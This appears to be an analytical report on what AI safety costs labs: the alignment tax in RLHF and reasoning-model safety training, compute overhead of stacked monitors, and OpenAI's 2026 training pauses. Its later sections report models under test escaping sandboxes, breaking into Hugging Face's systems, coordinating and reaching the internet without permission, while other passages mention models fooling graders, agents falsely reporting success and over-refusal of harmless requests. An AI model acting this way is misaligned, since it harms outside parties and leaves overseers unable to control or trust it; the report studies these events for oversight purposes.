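CircleCI also looked at the 20 organisations with the most activity on the main branch. They needed 1.3 test runs on feature branches for each run on the main branch, compared with 3.9 for the median team. Selecting organisations by main-branch activity would lower this ratio whatever their habits were, although CircleCI treats the low ratio as a habit that others should copy. These organisations also differed in starting about a third of their runs on a schedule or after some other event instead of when a developer submitted code.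 Checks for outdated packages, for example, can run overnight without making anyone wait. An AI lab could sort its own checks in the same way, so that only those that must block a release delay it.

Spotify has had to decide which controls to add. The number of code changes it merges each month has more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Much of its maintenance was already automatic. Spotify says in *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* that it has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involved.

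In 2026 one of these changes, an upgrade to a software package, passed all the checks and then failed in production, affecting users. According to Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Spotify is responding by strengthening its automatic safeguards, making it possible to reverse more changes at once, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software. This scheduling adds some lead time, since a change that is ready on Friday evening has to wait until Monday, but it means someone who understands the system is at work if it breaks. Spotify did not go back to having a person approve every change, because its volume of changes would have required a huge number of reviewers.

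Singer, Spotify's head of technology, thinks existing weaknesses show up sooner when everything changes faster, but doesn't think AI-written code is inherently worse. Outsiders can't check this because Singer gives no failure rates. DORA did find that AI adoption was associated with less stable delivery.

Small losses of quality built up across releases of Spotify's mobile app, but each version looked healthy, so no check on a single release would have caught the problem. An AI lab that compares each model update only with the previous one could miss the same kind of drift. To guard against this, it could also test each update against a version from six months earlier, running both comparisons at the same time.

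## What alignment and safeguards cost in model performance and computing power

Safety work at an AI lab has two drawbacks that ordinary software teams rarely face. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics or programming, and the systems that monitor a model in use need their own chips. DORA's metrics would not measure either one, but both can leave a lab with fewer resources for research.

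### Three kinds of alignment tax

The alignment tax is researchers' term for what a lab loses in performance, effort or time by making a model aligned. Wiktionary's entry on *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) treats alignment as a separate problem from competence, since a system can be very capable without trying to do what people want. According to the EA Forum's entry on *alignment tax*, Christiano thinks people can either get labs to accept the tax, for example by persuading them or helping them coordinate, or reduce it by developing methods that are easier to align.

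Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind an early aligned model called InstructGPT, divided the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

| Tax | What the lab loses | Leike's example from OpenAI | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability, compared with the unaligned model | Lower scores on question answering and translation | Indirect, through a weaker research tool |
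| Development | Staff time, computing power and pay for human feedback | Roughly 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3 | Fewer people and chips for other research |
| Time to deployment | Calendar time between pretraining and a sufficiently aligned model | Nine months at first, later about three | Direct, through a later release |

Most of the development tax came from outside the final training runs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that the two main stages of training for the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, together less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion calculations a second.) Leike's 5–20 per cent is a rough guess, but if it is about right, staff, human feedback and experiments made up most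 of the cost. Leike adds that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar amount of effort, but that labs probably do more alignment work on larger models because their higher development cost justifies it.

A performance tax delays nothing by itself. But AI models now write most of the code at major labs, so a lab whose model gets worse at programming has a worse tool for its own research. Researchers usually measure this tax with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

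performance tax = score before safety training − score after.

If a model solves 70 per cent of a set of problems before safety training and 66 per cent afterwards, the tax is four percentage points. If it solves 72 per cent afterwards, the tax is minus two.

Leike prefers to measure the tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the old score. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. Leike puts the tax at 40 per cent for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, but the three extra attempts add only 30 per cent. This measure makes it easier to see how a lower score would affect research, because a lab that needs 30 per cent more computing power for its coding agents can buy more chips, take them from experiments or accept worse code.

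Even a large tax can be tolerable if it applies to a small part of the budget. In Leike's example, AI systems do the alignment research for a new model, which would take 1 per cent of the model's development cost without a tax. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise this to 11 per cent, whereas the same tax on a product that millions of people use would be ruinous.

### Small models lost ability and large ones gained it

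*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported one of the first measurements of how alignment affects performance. The researchers used a very light form of alignment, putting 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request so that the model would continue in the same style. They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On two programming tests, the conversations made the small models noticeably worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the two largest models better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse. The paper warned that more intensive alignment could still reduce performance.

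The sample conversations came to 4,600 words, which the model had to process along with every request. Askell and colleagues removed this extra processing by training the model to answer as if the conversations were there. People who compared the two versions chose the one that still had the conversations about 53 per cent of the time. Labs often face this choice between doing extra computation once, during training, and doing it with every use.

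OpenAI trained InstructGPT using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI then trained the first model to give answers that the second predicted would rank highly. After this training, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French.

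Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by also training the model on eight examples of pretraining text for each attempt it made in reinforcement learning. This reduced the losses on every test and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. A simpler method, penalizing the model for drifting too far from the original, did not work on a small version even when they made the penalty 100 times stronger.

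Model size also mattered when Anthropic used human feedback to train models to be helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found "severe" losses in performance for small models across a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples and equally well with them. The training also made models already specialised in code better at programming, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

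By 2022, then, it was reasonable to expect the tax to disappear as models grew. Reasoning models reopened the question.

### The dispute over reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Labs make one by further training a language model on problems in mathematics, science and programming. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added safety training to finished reasoning models, using about 1,000 examples of harmful requests with suitable responses. It compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, a short, fixed piece of reasoning leads straight to a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning that another model wrote. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.

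| Version of the model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
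| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's scores by 31 points on average and left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by seven points and removed only half of the harmful answers. The AIME scores are imprecise because the test has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's ten-point drop there represents three questions. Scores on the other two tests also fell, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

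Huang and colleagues found that DirectRefusal caused similar losses in two other models of the same size, about 15 points each on GPQA. With SafeChain, one model lost a single point but became only slightly safer, while the other lost eight points and became no safer. These results contradicted those of SafeChain's creators, who had reported better safety and some gains in reasoning. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable if safety training came after reasoning training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax, and says that the repairs researchers had tried still left a slight loss.

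The training that did this damage was crude. It took ten minutes on eight chips, and every example in DirectRefusal was a refusal after a few words of thought. A model trained only on such examples could easily learn to think less about everything. If that is what happened, better training should greatly reduce the damage, and several groups have shown since 2025 that it can.

One approach is to change less of the model. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters, which are stored in large tables called matrices. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes each matrix and trains a much simpler correction to it. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, while a correction of rank 1, the simplest kind, needs only 8,192 numbers. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models on DirectRefusal this way. The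 models became about as safe as with full training and kept most of their reasoning ability, with slight losses on some tests and gains on others. The researchers argue that refusing harmful requests is a simple change that needs only a simple correction, whereas full training also disturbs many things that reasoning depends on.

Low-rank fine-tuning worked much less well on models that follow instructions without long reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found this themselves, as did Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Sun and Zhang's team tested one such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 64 per cent for following instructions before safety training, 52 per cent after two stages of ordinary safety training, and 29 per cent after the same two stages with low-rank fine-tuning.

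Sun, Zhang and colleagues propose gradient projection instead. Each step of training adjusts the model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. The researchers use a few hundred ordinary examples to find the directions that affect general abilities, then remove that part of the safety adjustment. In a toy model with two parameters, for example, safety training might change the first by +3 and the second by −1. If general ability depends only on the second, projection leaves changes of +3 and 0. In a single stage of safety training, projection kept the Qwen model's instruction-following score at 63 per cent, compared with 57 per cent without it.

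The repair lengthened training from one hour and 49 minutes to two hours and 56 minutes, although mixing in general data, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, took more than four hours. It also left the model slightly less safe than ordinary safety training did, and it recovered almost none of an eight-point loss on a test of robustness to altered wording. Sun, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the repair protects only the abilities that the ordinary examples represent, and only approximately.

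### A repair step by step

The simplest repair to follow changes only the training examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability because another model or a person wrote the examples, in a style unlike their own. Their method has four steps:

1. Take an existing set of safety examples, each with a harmful request, some reasoning about it and a safe answer.
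2. Ask the model that needs the training to put the reasoning into its own words, and then do the same with the answer.
3. Check the rewritten text automatically. If it runs on past a length limit, or the model comments on its instructions instead of rewriting, go back to the original text.
4. Train the model on the result with exactly the same settings as before.

The mathematics of training suggests why this might help. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Training pushes up the model's score for each word in the examples, with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. The push is therefore more than nine times as strong for a word with a 5 per cent chance (0.95) as for one with a 90 per cent chance (0.1). When the examples use the model's own phrasing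 rather than someone else's, less of the training goes into changing how the model writes and more goes into what is new, the decision to refuse.

Xie and colleagues tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in Huang and colleagues' table. Its average on four reasoning tests was 57.8 per cent. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut this to 18.5 per cent, while training on the rewritten examples left it at 48.7 per cent. The share of safe responses fell only from 99.5 to 96.3 per cent. Rewriting therefore removed about three-quarters of the loss, but the remaining nine points are still a large loss. With another set of examples, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only three of the 17 points lost. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, which suggests that much of the usual safety training disrupts other abilities without improving safety.

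### When the loss moves somewhere else

The smallest reported taxes come from a method that combines several of these ideas. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with what they call verifiable rewards. A second AI model marks each response on four points: whether the reasoning considers safety, whether it contains anything harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the answer offers something useful. The model being trained practises mathematics and programming at the same time, and gradient projection removes the part of each safety adjustment that would worsen its performance in them.

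| Model | Average on general tests before | After reinforcement learning with one safety reward | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% |

Two of the three models ended with slightly higher average scores than they began with, and the researchers say the method effectively eliminates the tax. However, some individual scores fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent on one programming test, and a gain in general knowledge offset part of that drop in its average.

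Safety training hurt performance more on a separate test of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 per cent of these requests before safety training, 48 per cent afterwards, and 22 per cent with extra training on harmless requests. The version with the good results in the table appears to be the one that refused 48 per cent, because the safety scores match. These tests use requests chosen because models tend to misjudge them, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be much lower. Still, a model can become less useful without its benchmark scores falling, because ordinary benchmarks contain few questions that sound dangerous.

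The formula for the tax is therefore only as good as the choice of tests. The result also depends on how the tax is defined. Sun, Liu and colleagues set the tax to zero whenever a model improves, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues allow it to be negative.

### Whether the results apply to frontier labs

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than those of the leading labs. The main exception is SAVeR², which Sun, Liu and colleagues also applied to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent, but the researchers report no other general score for it, and this test doesn't measure long reasoning.

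Companies also order their training differently. Huang and colleagues train for reasoning first and then safety, which they describe as a simplified version of how companies produce such models. They note that DeepSeek's report describes a final stage that makes the model more helpful and harmless while "simultaneously refining its reasoning capabilities". A lab that trains for both at once can notice a loss in mathematics in time to correct it. OpenAI has gone further in this direction and, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models.

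For these reasons, the 31-point loss shows how much damage careless training can do, but it is a poor estimate of how much performance a frontier lab loses through safety training. The repairs are better evidence, since a lab with more staff, better data and more computing power should be able to do at least as well as a university group. The size of the remaining loss is less certain. A one-point loss could matter on the hardest research problems, which the benchmarks hardly cover, and more capable models may need different and more demanding alignment training.

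Alignment can also begin in pretraining, for instance by removing harmful documents from the training text. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and others did this, producing models that wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at predicting language. Filtering means later training doesn't have to undo what the model would have learned from those documents. But it can also remove knowledge that legitimate users need, such as biology that applies to both vaccines and weapons, and restoring that knowledge takes more training.

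The alignment tax is hard to measure when alignment starts during pretraining, because there is no earlier unaligned model to compare against. A lab would have to pretrain the same model twice, once with the filter and once without. Few labs would do that at full size, so they have to estimate the tax from small models, and Bai and colleagues' results show that such estimates can be too high.

### Classifiers and the 20 per cent monitoring overhead

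A lab does safety training once per model, but some safeguards use computing power whenever the model runs. Safety classifiers like Anthropic's do this, and they also block some harmless requests. Larger classifiers tend to make fewer mistakes but use more computing power, so a lab can often reduce one by accepting more of the other.

Labs can keep both costs down by checking in stages. Suppose a small classifier reads everything and uses 2 per cent as much computing power as the model itself. It sends the most suspicious 5 per cent of conversations to a larger classifier that uses 60 per cent as much as the model. The total is

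2% + 5% × 60% = 5%.

If the larger classifier ran on everything, the overhead would be 60 per cent. Wrong refusals should be counted separately, because even a classifier that uses almost no computing power can cause many of them. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, ten million harmless requests a day would lead to 50,000 wrong refusals. These make the product worse, but they hardly affect the pace of research unless the lab's own staff use the same safeguarded model.

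OpenAI also built its internal monitoring in stages. It expanded the system in August 2026 after a security incident and signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" (the computing power used to run the model, not train it), and said the figure varied substantially by type of work.

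The 20 per cent that monitoring adds to inference therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's computing. The new rules covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, along with all other use of Astra with tools. They did not cover pretraining. Within a monitored training run, only the model's attempts at tasks count as inference. If attempts take up 70 per cent of a run's computing power and updates to the model take up the rest, monitoring adds 14 per cent to the computing power the run needs.

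eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the cost as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That would be too high even if the whole cluster did monitored work. For every 100 chips doing the work, 20 would do the monitoring, so the monitors would occupy 20 of 120 chips, or a sixth. The share is smaller when the lab monitors only some of its work.

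| Monitored inference, as a share of all computing before monitoring | Extra chips needed to do the same work | Reduction in work if the lab adds no chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 12% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

OpenAI does not say which row is closest to its own case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research. It is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a customer's request takes.

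Research would probably slow by less than the last column, because it also depends on people, ideas and data. If we assume that research output grows with the square root of computing power, a lab in the 30 per cent row that adds no chips would lose about 3 per cent of its output, and a year's research would take 11 extra days. If experiments are almost the only bottleneck, which becomes more likely as AI does more of the other work, the loss approaches the full 5.7 per cent, or about 22 days. Both delays are much smaller than "20 per cent" might suggest.

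The 20 per cent overhead also excludes time lost to alarms. If OpenAI's system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A six-hour pause in a run on 10,000 chips would leave 60,000 chip-hours unused. The figure also leaves out the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that OpenAI reported in the same announcement and attributed to securing its research environments, which included isolating programs from the internet and from one another.

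Monitoring can also save computing power. A lab in the 30 per cent row breaks even on computing power if its monitors prevent faults that would have wasted about 6 per cent as much as its research uses. For example, a monitor might reveal in the first week of a training run that the model is earning rewards by fooling the grader. If staff would otherwise have found out after ten weeks and started again, the early detection saves nine weeks of computing. OpenAI has not published how often this happens.

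### When the tax is negative

Some researchers argue that the gains from alignment can exceed the losses, and InstructGPT is their best example. People who compared answers to customers' requests preferred those from the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The computing power needed to run a model of this type is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so OpenAI could provide better answers to those requests with about 1 per cent of the computing power. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was close to −99 per cent. Leike explains that models straight from pretraining are difficult to use because they haven't been trained to help users.

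Reliable models can also save their users work. If a coding agent wrongly reports success on 4 per cent of its tasks, and each false report wastes five hours of a developer's time, the average loss is 12 minutes per task. Training that halves the rate would save six minutes per task. The lab would benefit both from selling a better agent and from using it, since its own researchers rely on it too. OpenAI's recent alignment work includes training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations and less likely to exploit weaknesses in their graders, and customers would pay for both improvements.

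The argument is strong for this kind of alignment, but it doesn't apply to all safety work. People liked InstructGPT mostly because it followed instructions, which is not the same as avoiding harm. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but much more toxic text when they asked for toxicity. Bai and colleagues also found a tension between being helpful and being harmless, although it eased as models grew. Leike points out that the comparisons in InstructGPT's favour leave out content restrictions, which can stop people from doing legitimate work.

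Leike gives the image generator DALL·E 2 as a possible case of lost business. OpenAI released it with more cautious safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. More people adopted those competitors. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the reason. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download.

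Other safety work has no obvious buyer. Someone who wants help with a weapon will not pay more for a refusal, and the people it protects are usually not customers. Monitoring an unreleased model during a lab's own research adds nothing that users can see, and the OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers directly. The lab benefits if monitoring finds a fault that would have ruined a training run, but if it prevents a rare disaster outside the lab, most of the benefit goes to other people.

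Commercial pressure also tends to produce the profitable kind of alignment without any safety policy, because a lab that wants to sell a coding agent has to make it follow instructions and report its results honestly. Users benefit when this work has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, but the money it brings in funds other safeguards only if the lab chooses to spend it on them.

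## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models twice in 2026, both times after models took unauthorised actions during testing. Between the two pauses, it slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had dangerous hacking capabilities. OpenAI published dates and some computing figures for these interruptions, which can be used to examine whether the delays came from its existing safety procedures or from gaps in them.

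| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission, and work continues |
| June 27 | Staff investigate a security alert and decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 10–12 | Models under test break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers its models' role and shuts down a service used for training |
| Late July | A two-week pause in RL training begins |
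| August 7 | OpenAI says Astra may have critical hacking abilities and tightens its controls |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large RL run |
| September 3 | OpenAI announces GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | An agent under test reaches the internet again, which leads to the second pause |
| September 28 | OpenAI delays the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | Training resumes |

### Warnings that did not stop the work

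In July, models taking an internal test of hacking ability got out of their closed test environment. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff repaired the service and let the hacking tests resume, without realising that agents had been coordinating. The break-in at Hugging Face began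 within days.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's technical report as saying, a little less strongly, that they "could have". People and software had detected the problem, but nobody with all the information had the job of stopping the work.

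OpenAI also did not run AI monitors on these evaluations, although it already used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because the investigators used what they learned from the incident to make their monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on one in June.

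The evaluations used reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that makes a model refuse, but not to leave out monitoring, since a test can be monitored without weakening the model.

On July 20 OpenAI shut down a service that ran code for its training runs, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work were still going on in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, losing the use of a model whose RL training had begun only that spring.

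### Astra and the largest training run

OpenAI slowed work on Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face incident, because of a result in its own tests. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which its safety framework requires safeguards even during development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first time a leading lab has publicly slowed work on a model because of its hacking ability.

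Astra could now run only in more secure research environments, so much of the Astra work was on hold until staff moved it there. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. On August 18, eleven days after the finding, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still on hold.

OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run the longest, keeping it on hold after the two-week pause ended while smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved. It restarted the run on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began with the shutdown on July 20, it lasted 39 days, nearly three times as long as the pause. The delayed large runs were for future versions of Astra, so most of this delay would affect later models rather than the upcoming one.

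By September 1 OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the new safeguards were good enough for release. It announced GPT-6 Astra two days later for a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow. The wider rollout had begun by September 8, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it has not published its original target date. The announcement came 27 days after the August 7 finding. The delay may have been shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI would have spent some of that time on final tests anyway, or longer, because the July restrictions may already have set Astra back.

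The delay brought some measurable safety gains. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so 56 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the delay probably explains only part of the improvement. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens the control that the company says would have given early warning in July.

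### The second pause

The new controls failed within five weeks of their announcement. On September 20, an agent working on a search task contacted a public chatbot from a test that should have been offline. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and this time it also stopped all use of them inside the company (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked the system again to look for others.

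OpenAI resumed both training and internal use on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to pause came hours after a disclosure on September 25, which would make the pause six days long. The longer figure seems more likely because an OpenAI manager wrote at the time that use of the models "remains stopped", which suggests the stop had begun earlier.

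During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The exercise also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers then released updated versions. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) lists several popular programs that the flaw could have affected. The delay therefore benefited users of those programs.

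The September incident was far less serious than the one in July, and OpenAI reacted much faster. It stopped its most advanced work for up to 11 days over one agent's limited access, though it had stopped nothing in May when agents used the internet without authorisation. OpenAI had evidently become much more willing to halt work, and it told Condon's news agency that it expects to "hit pause" again.

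Stopping internal use probably disrupted research more than it would have a few months earlier, because OpenAI's researchers had come to rely on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for mid-August:

- Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June the figure had been below one.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000.
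- Agents still needed help. Over six months, more than half of the tasks they completed that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

These figures measure running time and spending, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person does. Researchers could presumably fall back on older models in September, but OpenAI hasn't said how much work they lost.

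The pause did not cause OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. The company's researchers had found that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An ordinary release check had found a fault in the model, and the delay gave OpenAI time to correct it.

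### Where the computing power went

OpenAI reported that when it restricted Astra, the computing power allocated to RL work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the week after August 7. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out the proportions. If A is the computing that Astra-class models had before August 7 and B is what the others had, then

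0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A.

Astra-class models therefore began with about a quarter of the total.

| RL computing, with the total before August 7 set to 100 | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concludes that computing power will shift to other uses when new controls restrict one of them. Researchers likewise described finding other work for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

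A steady total does not prove that research continued at the same pace. A chip counts the same whether it runs the most important experiment in the company or one that somebody started because the chip was free. Researchers had presumably put Astra first for a reason, so the work that replaced it was probably worth less to them. Suppose each unit of computing in the table originally produced one unit of progress, and each of the 12.8 units that moved to other models produced v. Progress after the restrictions would be

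84.9 + 12.8v.

Progress fell by 2 per cent if the replacement work was as useful as the work it replaced, by 9 per cent if it was half as useful, and by 15 per cent if it was useless. OpenAI's data are not enough to determine which of these cases is correct.

The comparison also begins after the July shutdown, which had already caused what OpenAI calls a "sharp decline" in computing for RL training. The total that barely changed after August 7 was therefore already reduced. However, most of the Astra-class computing between July 20 and August 6 went to testing security and safety improvements, so some of the later fall may not have been lost capability research. The figures cover a single week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed.

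OpenAI's number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, while the restrictions were in force, but this does not necessarily mean that research sped up. OpenAI's supply of computing had grown a lot since 2025, and the measure counts ten small experiments for more than one large run. A lab that held back its biggest run and did many small ones instead would therefore see this number rise.

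This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Chips can be busy while the most important project waits. OpenAI moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment, and its engineers checked each type of research work before letting it resume. A count of chips doesn't measure that effort. OpenAI has not put a figure on the cost or said how many days any project lost, so its statement is hard to test.

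OpenAI restricted one class of models, and most of the freed computing went to other models. This shift is less welcome to anyone who wants safety rules to slow AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the data also measures what a restriction achieves inside "one company that wanted it to work". A rule that applies to a single model may make that model safer but do little to slow the lab.

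### Whether OpenAI lost ground

In the scores OpenAI published at launch, Astra's results against its rivals were mixed. If the pauses had badly hurt OpenAI, Astra might have been clearly behind.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
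| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks through typed commands) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on all but two of the tests for which OpenAI reported both models' scores. The newsletter Latent Space wrote on launch day that Astra was "cleanly beating Fable 5.1 on many metrics". But OpenAI chose which tests to show, and Fable 5.1 was well ahead on the combined index, where Astra scored barely higher than Sol.

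The pauses probably don't explain that gap. Sol, which OpenAI finished before any of them, already scored below Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 on the same index. An earlier launch would have given OpenAI more weeks to sell Astra, but it would not have raised Astra's scores. If the pauses did set OpenAI back, the effect would appear in the models that depended on the delayed runs, where it would be hard to separate from other causes, such as the behaviour that held back GPT-6.1.

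Two of OpenAI's rivals, Anthropic and Meta, reported that their models had escaped from test environments. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, only two of which involved an OpenAI model. A developer loses less ground by pausing if its competitors have to stop for similar repairs.

### How many days earlier controls might have saved

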